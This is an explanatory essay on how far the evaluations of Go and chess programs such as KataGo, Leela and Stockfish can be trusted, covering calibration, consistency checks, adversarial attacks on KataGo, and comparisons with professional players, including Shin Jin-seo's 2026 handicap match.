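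### Win rate and score lead

A win rate that forecasts games between programs can be unreliable for games between people. *Go players should not trust AI win rate* (Rendu, 2023) used a large database of online and professional games to measure how often human players win, depending on their strength and the stage of the game. The human win rate was significantly lower than the program's, even for professionals of 9 dan, the highest rank.

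KataGo, according to Rendu, was the first Go program to estimate the final score as well as the chance of winning. A simple model shows how the two are related. If s is a player's lead in points, the chance of winning is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

where β measures how reliably the players turn a small lead into a win. It rises with their skill and as the game nears its end. The values of β in this table are invented.

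| Players and stage | β | Win rate with a 2-point lead | Win rate with a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, early in the game | 0.05 | 52% | 62% |
| Strong programs, early | 0.5 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Strong programs, near the end | 2.3 | 99% | almost 100% |

A lead of two points can therefore mean anything from an even game to a nearly certain win. The score lead depends less on who is playing than the win rate does, so it is often more useful to a human player, who can judge how hard the lead will be to keep.

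The win rate also hides large mistakes by a player who is far ahead. In the second row of the table, a player who wastes half of a 20-point lead lowers the win rate only from 99.995 to 99.3 percent. AlphaGo, which aimed only to win, was known for giving away points in this way. In a close game, a small loss of points has the opposite effect. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, collected 1,000 positions in which one move was at least four points worse than another by KataGo's estimate. KataGo's average win rate was 48.6 percent after the better move and 4.6 percent after the worse one. (They deliberately chose positions with a large gap in win rate, so four points usually matter less.)

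Chess programs traditionally state an advantage in pawns, which also has to be converted into a chance of winning. The chess site Lichess converts an advantage of c hundredths of a pawn into an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)), with a draw counting as half a win. One extra pawn gives 59 percent and three give 75 percent. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the site, describes how to compare this formula with the results of real players. The post analysed about 4,500 recent games with Stockfish, kept those between closely matched players with at least one rated above 2500, and measured how well the players scored from each level of advantage.

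A score estimate cannot independently check the win rate, because both come from the same network. If KataGo evaluates a doomed ring of stones as safe, it will also count those stones in the score. In the pass attack, its score estimates were as wrong as its win rates.

### Calibration can hide a blind spot

Anyone with enough game records can test whether a program's win rates are calibrated by grouping positions by win rate and counting the results in each group. For example, players the program gives a 99 percent chance of winning should win 99 percent of the time.

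Positions from the same game should not be counted as independent evidence, because they share a result and often share an error. The forum post *Leela Elf applied to the Metta vs. Ben David game* examines 135 successive differences between win-rate estimates in a single game. Their signs changed between plus and minus only about 45 times, while random signs would have changed about 67 times. Chance alone would produce so few changes less than once in 10,000 tries. We would expect this pattern if lasting features of the board misled the program. A hundred positions from one game are therefore much weaker evidence than one position from each of a hundred games.

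Even a perfect result on this test can hide a blind spot. For example, a Go program might give itself a 99 percent chance of winning in each of a million positions from separate games. It might win 99.1 percent of the time from 99.9 percent of these positions, but always lose from the other 0.1 percent, which contain a shape it misjudges.

| Positions | Number | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
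| Ordinary | 999,000 | 990,009 | 99.1% |
| With the misjudged shape | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 990,009 | 99.0% |

The program's forecast is almost exactly right overall but completely wrong about 1,000 positions. No statistical test of the total would detect the error, because the observed 99.0009 percent differs from the forecast 99 percent by about a tenth of the usual random variation in a sample of this size.

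A tester who grouped the positions by shape would notice the error at once, because the program would have won none of the 1,000 positions with the shape, where its evaluations predicted 990 wins. But the tester would have to think of the shape first. Studying the program's unexpected losses would help, since the shape occurs in one position in 1,000 but accounts for 1,000 of the 9,991 losses, or about one in ten. Self-play records may not contain these losses, though, because both copies of the program rate the shape as safe and so may not attack it.

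The average becomes useless once an opponent can steer the game. If the misjudged shape occurs in a share q of the positions, the program wins

0.991 × (1 − q)

of the games. With q = 0.001, this is 99.0 percent. An opponent who creates the shape in half of the games reduces it to 49.6 percent, and one who creates it in 97 percent of them reduces it to 3 percent. The program still gives itself a 99 percent chance every time. Kellin Pelrine's wins against JBXKata005, reported by FAR AI, show how completely a person can change the mix of positions.

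### Checking a program against itself

Software testers often face programs whose correct output nobody knows. Metamorphic testing, which Segura, Towey and colleagues describe in *Metamorphic Testing: Testing the Untestable*, compares a program's outputs for related inputs instead. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr state the general logic in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If some inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, then their unknown true answers must satisfy a relation Q. When the program's answers break Q, at least one is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

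In the simplest case, two positions must have the same value V, but the program gives them evaluations e₁ and e₂. Then

|e₁ − V| + |e₂ − V| ≥ |e₁ − e₂|

so at least one evaluation is off by at least half the difference between them.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero:

- **Forced moves.** When a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning.
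- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, chess has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap their positions and the turn passes to the other colour, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should barely change after the program plays the move it considers best.

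For the board transformations, the researchers generated random positions with four pieces on each side. They took the other positions from the middlegames of master-level games. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. The researchers also tested Stockfish, with its search set so that it played about as well as Leela. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than the stated amount, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

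| Check | Positions | Leela, over 0.1 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% | 1.1% |

The two programs' rates are not directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily than Leela does. This exaggerates the differences between Stockfish's evaluations.

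Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate. Random sampling misses many contradictions. Using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising boards, the researchers raised the share of positions with a difference above 0.5 from 0.05 percent to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. Leela searched 1,600 positions per evaluation in these tests.

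These contradictions prove that at least one of the evaluations is wrong about the game-theoretic value. Two different evaluations of a rotated board could in principle both be right as forecasts of games between copies of Leela, if the copies play better on one version than on the other. But if the evaluations before and after a forced move differ, at least one is wrong even as a forecast, because the same game continues.

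### Are the contradictions faults in the program?

*Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) describes similar tests on more than 40,000 positions. Stockfish 15 broke every relation tested. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced this result but questioned its importance. The original tests had Stockfish look only ten turns ahead, five for each player, and many of the positions were random boards or puzzles.

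Both groups counted a pair of evaluations x and y as contradictory only if the absolute difference |x − y| and the relative difference |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) each exceeded a limit. The relative limit matters because a change from a ten-pawn advantage to an eleven-pawn advantage is unimportant, whereas a change from half a pawn to one and a half can decide the game. In one set of results, 30.93 percent of positions exceeded the lowest limits (a tenth of a pawn and 0.05), and 10.48 percent exceeded the highest (one pawn and 0.5).

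A position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games shows how large a contradiction can be. Looking 20 turns ahead, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. In the mirrored position, it gave Black, who now had White's pieces, an advantage of 2.17 pawns. The absolute difference is 1.51 pawns, and the relative difference is 1.51 / 2.83 = 0.53. This pair therefore exceeds even the loosest limits.

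Martin and colleagues found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. For any given position, the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain search depth. They traced most of the contradictions to the order in which the program examines moves, and concluded that this is "not a bug, but a feature" of how chess programs search.

That is a reasonable conclusion for Stockfish's developers, who want to know whether the code works as intended. But someone relying on the evaluation needs to know whether it is accurate, and a shallow search that gives two different values for equivalent positions has misjudged at least one of them, even if the code works as intended. The replication does show that a high rate of contradictions in a quick test is weak evidence of how the program performs when it has more time.

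### What consistency leaves out

Passing all four consistency checks used on Leela doesn't prove that a program's evaluations are correct, because a program that rated every chess position as a draw would also pass. The checks are especially weak against blind spots that depend on a recognisable shape. If a program misjudges Penrose's fortress, it will probably misjudge the mirror image in the same way, so the two wrong evaluations will agree.

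A test that finds no contradictions also covers only the positions tested. Fluri and colleagues found no difference above 0.75 in Leela's evaluations of the 400,000 mirrored positions. If those positions had been a random sample of all legal ones, we could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such differences was below 3 / 400,000, or 0.00075 percent. Tromp estimates that there are 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions, so a rate just below that limit would still mean more than 10^39 contradictions.

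Tests outside chess show that consistency in one respect need not carry over to another. Fluri and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast future events. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo missed this total by more than 0.2 in 52.6 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9 percent. Telling the models to work out the opposite question and answer both together reduced GPT-4's rate to 2.9 percent. But the same instruction made GPT-4 less consistent across different wordings of a question, and the share of questions whose answers differed by more than 0.2 rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

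They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A separate model predicted whether court cases involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. An evaluator can spot these conflicts without knowing the right decision in any of the cases.

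A check proves an error only if the two inputs are equivalent. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to evaluate 500 chess positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. For each model, at most 10.6 percent of the paired evaluations were within three pawns of each other. In 223 of the original positions, a player still had the right to castle, which disappears when the board is rotated. They kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated similarly, so for those 223 the test relies on Stockfish's judgement as well as the rules of chess. The failures are still far too common for castling to explain them.

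The way researchers report a check can also hide failures. The language models often wrongly labeled a rotated position illegal instead of evaluating it. An average over the pairs with two ordinary evaluations would have covered only 32 of the 500 pairs for one model and 366 for another, so Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of all pairs that were consistent.

In Go, positions that look almost the same may have very different values. Chen and colleagues paired positions that differed in the location of a single stone. In one version, a certain move threatened a group that White had to save, and KataGo estimated Black's win rate after the move at 48 percent on average. In the other version, the group had one more liberty, so White could ignore the move, and the estimate fell to 4.6 percent. A large change after a small edit is therefore evidence of an error only if the tester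 has a reason, such as a symmetry of the rules, to expect the value to stay the same.

### Checking an evaluation with more search

A position's game-theoretic value assumes perfect play, so a move can preserve or worsen the player's result but never improve it. Anyone can use this fact to check a program's evaluations of a recorded game. If White's win rate jumps from 1 to 99 percent when White makes a move, the program was wrong about the position either before or after the move. A fall in White's win rate after White's own move doesn't show that the program was wrong, because White may have blundered.

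Wu saw a less formal version of this problem when he first tried to build a 9×9 opening book. He told Go Magic that KataGo kept changing its evaluations of lines and finding refutations of its own play. Readers can test an evaluation before relying on it by following the program's recommended line for several moves and checking whether the evaluation changes suddenly.

Another option is to compare the network's first estimate with the result of a long search. When they disagree about which side is ahead, the network is usually wrong. More search also makes a program more consistent. In the recommended-move test, Fluri and colleagues found differences above 0.25 in 11.2 percent of positions when Leela used only its network, 0.2 percent when it searched 400 positions, and 0.03 percent when it searched 3,200.

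Comparing the network with the search can't reveal an error that the search doesn't correct. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's website about the attack on KataGo, includes five games with positions in which KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits. Because the search relies on the network, the two may agree only because they share an error.

### Agreement between programs

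A second program can provide a more independent check. If two programs each misjudge 1 percent of positions and their errors are unrelated, both misjudge only one position in 10,000. But if half of each program's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong in at least 0.5 percent of positions, so the second program removes only about half of the risk.

Go programs may agree because they share the same flaw. This is a serious concern, since they have a common tendency to misjudge rings of stones. Agreement between the chess programs Stockfish and Leela is stronger evidence that an evaluation is right, because the two search differently and often fail on different positions. It is still not proof, particularly now that Stockfish is trained on a Leela network's evaluations.

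Disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement. If one program gives White a very high chance of winning and another gives Black a very high chance, at least one is wrong, so the position needs closer study. Estimates of 60 and 75 percent do not contradict each other in the same way, because each is a forecast of games between players like the program that produced it, and those players may differ in strength.

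### What an adversary's results prove

Consistency checks test individual evaluations, whereas a trained adversary tests whether errors cost games. Its results set a minimum for exploitability. The main adversary of Wang and colleagues won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's average result was 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946. When each side plays both colours equally often, the value of the game averages 0, because whichever colour wins under perfect play, each player has it half the time. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least

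0 − (−0.946) = 0.946

where 1 is the maximum. (This ignores the small sampling error in 1,000 games.)

If an adversary wins only 3 percent of its games, the same calculation gives −0.94, which is uninformative because exploitability can't be below 0. The program might be nearly unbeatable, or the adversary might be weak. Anyone relying on such a result needs to know how much computation the attack used, whether the adversary trained against this program, and whether the same method has found weaknesses in similar programs.

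A loss also doesn't show which of KataGo's evaluations was wrong, because KataGo may have been right to be confident early in the game. To find the error, someone has to go through the game and show that, at some point, the adversary could force a win while KataGo still expected to win. In the ring games, a strong human player could often show this by working out the capture move by move.

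## Are human experts' judgements any more reliable?

Human experts also evaluate positions that nobody has solved, and the same standard applies to their judgements. For centuries, the best Go players had nobody stronger to correct them, so a mistake they all shared could last for generations. Programs have since changed some of these players' firmest opinions within a few years.

### The early 3-3 invasion

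Go players often open by placing a stone on a corner's star point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The invader usually takes the corner, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals used to teach that this exchange was bad for the invader early in the game, when the board is mostly empty and a wall is most useful. AlphaGo and later programs invaded early, and professionals now do the same.

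The programs also changed how the invasion continues. The invader used to play two further moves on the second line, which secured the corner but made the wall more solid. Programs often leave out these moves and play elsewhere. In *go lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, thinks the main lesson of the programs' openings is that a player can break off any standard sequence early if the position on the rest of the board justifies it.

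Professionals' old opinion of the early invasion resembled a blind spot, because they confidently rated the same kind of move poorly in game after game. But nobody has proved that they were wrong. The main evidence against their opinion is that strong programs rate the invasion highly. The programs also win with it, but they would beat people with other openings too.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured whether professionals play better since they began learning from programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, they used a strong program to judge professionals' moves from before and after AlphaGo. Beheim (2025) reports in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that they found better moves and many more new ideas in the opening in games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters*, a review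 of how programs have affected elite players, reports that new moves also became associated with better decisions.

The review describes two other studies that help identify the cause. In one, the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free program of the new type appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. In the other, players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

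Measuring the quality of play with a program makes imitation look like understanding, because a player who copies a program's move gets a perfect score even if the program is wrong. Players do seem to copy programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the two increased over time and rose steeply after 2017.

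### Counting errors in close games

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of professionals and programs in 200 professional games played since 2016 and 200 games from computer tournaments. KataGo examined each position with 1,000 visits, and a move counted as an error if KataGo estimated that it lost more than three points compared with the best move.

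By this count, the programs looked much worse than the professionals, erring on 21 percent of their moves compared with 5 percent. The researchers explain that a program far ahead may give up points to play safely, and one hopelessly behind may keep attacking where a professional would resign. They therefore counted only the moves played before KataGo's win rate first left the 10 to 90 percent range. In these contested positions, the programs' error rate was 2.1 percent, less than half the professionals' 4.4 percent.

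The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate then rose to 5 to 10 percent in the middlegame and approached 15 percent around moves 170 to 190, while the programs' rate stayed low. The researchers suggest that complexity, tiredness and time pressure may all contribute.

Professionals may also be choosing harder positions than they used to. Cerioli and colleagues measured how entangled a position is by adding stones at random and checking how much KataGo's forecasts for different groups and areas changed together. Professional games have become more entangled since about 2008, especially between 2016 and 2019.

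The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so the 2.1 percent figure does not describe superhuman programs in particular. Many of their games were very one-sided, with a median final lead of 70.5 points compared with 12.4 for the professionals. Once a weak program fell far enough behind, its later mistakes no longer counted. The programs' games also left the contested range sooner, so their average depends more on opening moves, where professionals also rarely err.

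A more basic problem is that KataGo's evaluations determined what counted as an error. If KataGo rates a wrong move above the right one, a professional who plays the right move is marked as making an error, while a program that makes the same misjudgement as KataGo is not. KataGo did not play in any of the games, but the researchers acknowledge that its evaluations may favour programs with a similar design and that it can misjudge certain shapes.

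This bias could explain the whole difference only if about half of the errors KataGo found in the professionals' play were not really errors, or if it missed about half of the programs' errors. The first is unlikely in ordinary games, given how easily KataGo beats professionals. The second is harder to rule out, though the programs would have to share many of KataGo's mistakes. The professionals probably do err more often than the programs, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and the method cannot find positions that people evaluate more accurately than KataGo.

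### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He played Black with two handicap stones, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. By KataGo's estimate, he began each game about 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 percent chance of winning. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four high-end graphics cards.

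Shin Jin-seo thought he could not win an even game against KataGo, but that a three-stone handicap would give him the advantage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that before the match he put his chances below 10 percent if a game became a fight and at 60 to 70 percent if he could reach the endgame. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success.

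In the first game, KataGo's second move was a strange, distant approach to one of Shin's corners. Son quotes Shin in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made a month of preparation useless. Shin's estimated win rate stayed at 99 percent until move 76 and had fallen into the 80s by move 90, according to NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到*. At move 103, he tried to split White's groups, and the estimate turned in KataGo's favour for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind.

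Early in the second game, KataGo played the once-despised 3-3 invasion in the lower right, and Shin chose a long sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo made it popular. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence lasted 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board. Shin played it from memory, which left less room for complications.

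Later, Shin could have connected his stones safely in the centre, but he cut a large white group in two instead. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo calculated a lower win rate for fighting. His win rate dipped to 89 percent during the fight, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

In the third game, KataGo began differently, and Shin spent almost two and a half minutes on his first reply. He had studied a line that gave him a very high win rate, but he deliberately chose another. In Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, the commentator Park Jung-sang notes that Shin knowingly accepted small losses to keep the position simple. Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times reports that his win rate stayed at or above 95 percent, while Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* says it never fell below 99 percent.

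### The distance between Shin, KataGo and perfect play

The table compares Shin's estimated lead at the start of each game with the margin at the end.

| Game | Lead at the start | Margin at the end | Points lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | −28.8 (estimate when he resigned) | 47.3 |
| 2 | 18.5 | +4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 18.5 | +11.5 | 7 |

A fair komi in an even game is about seven points, so in theory a player who loses only seven points to KataGo could play a close game against it without any handicap or komi. Morse draws this conclusion from the third game but immediately adds that he doesn't believe it. Shin gave up some of those points on purpose, and he could avoid fights because he was ahead. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that defending would probably not win an even game, so he would have to return to his usual fighting style.

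Ratings make the gap look much larger. Beheim notes that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's developers reported 5,185 for their program. A difference of 1,285 points would give the human about one win in 1,600 even games. This is compatible with a small gap per move, because small losses add up. A player who loses 0.15 points more than the opponent on each of 120 moves ends up 18 points behind, which is enough to lose nearly every even game but can be offset by a two-stone handicap.

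According to Morse, the Chinese program Fine Art wins around 90 percent of its online games against professionals who receive a two-stone handicap. The professionals therefore win only about one in ten games from a starting position that KataGo rates as 99 percent won for them. The 99 percent is a forecast for players like KataGo, who would rarely waste such a lead.

Shin did much better than that, but three games are too few to tell how much better he is. Two wins in three are compatible with a true chance of winning each game of between about 9 and 99 percent. A player with a 30 percent chance in each game would win at least two of three about 22 percent of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

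The match conditions matter too. KataGo can play more aggressively in handicap games, using what it learned from training games in which one copy searched more than the other. Morse thinks the organisers had turned down some of these features. Morse also says the sponsors are considering stronger settings for future matches, including letting KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

The match is even weaker evidence of how far KataGo is from perfect play. KataGo started so far behind that it was probably losing from the first move, so its two defeats don't prove that it made a mistake. Its win in the first game shows that Shin made mistakes. Professionals used to guess that the best of them would need about three stones against a perfect player, but nobody can test this. A perfect player might not even do better than KataGo from a lost position. If only winning counts, every move there has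 the same game-theoretic value, so a player can't use those values to pick a move that a human will answer badly.

Shin does not appear to have used a known blind spot. No cyclic group or gift of two stones appears in the published accounts of the games, and he had said beforehand that clever moves no longer lure programs into mistakes as they did in AlphaGo's time. He did take advantage of KataGo's style, though this is not a blind spot. He thinks the program's weakness is that it is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when behind. KataGo's lack of information about what its opponent has memorised is not a blind spot either, but it meant the program could not take into account that a very complicated sequence would be easy for Shin.

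### Two kinds of error

Morse believes that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games of the match, but could not reliably tell which of two lines was better when one left him seven points ahead and the other nine. In his opinion, KataGo's advantage was its judgement of such positions. This is almost the reverse of the common view that computers calculate better and people have better judgement. It is one expert's impression, without measurements to support it, but it fits the pattern of errors in contested positions. Professionals did worst late in the game, when many small differences matter and they may be tired or short of time.

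Rings of stones are an exception, because a person can judge them better than KataGo by counting liberties. Kellin Pelrine has won games by using this advantage, but it applies only to a rare kind of position.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* divides knowledge into what people and machines share, what only people have and what only machines have. The value of the early 3-3 invasion, if the programs are right about it, was machine-only knowledge until professionals learned it. Only people knew how to judge large rings until KataGo partly learned to do so. People can often learn a new idea from a few examples, but they still make mistakes when they apply it under pressure.

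### When should a person overrule the program?

Someone who uses KataGo to study a game can combine its judgement with their own. Suppose the program names the wrong winner in 100 of 10,000 positions, ten of which involve rings. A strong player names the wrong winner in 1,000 positions but is right about all ten rings. The results depend on when the player overrules the program (all numbers are invented):

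| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Always follow the player | 1,000 |
| Always follow the program | 100 |
| Overrule the program only on rings | 90 |
| Also overrule it in 200 other positions, and be right in 40 of them | 210 |

Overruling the program helps only if the player is right more than half the time when they do it. The gain is small in ordinary games, where an overconfident player soon loses it, but large when an opponent deliberately creates rings. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could nearly always take over in these positions and save the ring, so a human and a program together can do better than the program alone, provided the amateur recognises the danger in time.

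A player can most safely overrule a program after working out a line to the end. If every defence fails and the ring of stones is captured, the program's estimate doesn't matter. A vague feeling that a position is bad deserves much less weight against KataGo, because professionals' feelings about openings have often differed from the programs' evaluations.

A player can also test a move by entering it and letting the program search from the resulting position. This helps most with good moves that the search would otherwise neglect, though the player may have to enter several more moves before the evaluation changes.

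People have improved KataGo in a similar way. Morse says that members of an online computer Go group look for positions that it misreads, usually very complicated fights over whether a group lives, so that its developers can train it on them. People also learn from programs. After Shin's match, Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of such learning, even three stones would have been difficult for a human.

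Professionals who learn from programs give a less independent second opinion. Cerioli and colleagues mention earlier research in which players who used programs made better moves but converged on fewer patterns. A professional who studied an opening with KataGo and agrees with its evaluation may only be repeating it, so the agreement is weak evidence that the evaluation is right. Agreement about a ring is stronger evidence if the professional has counted the liberties.
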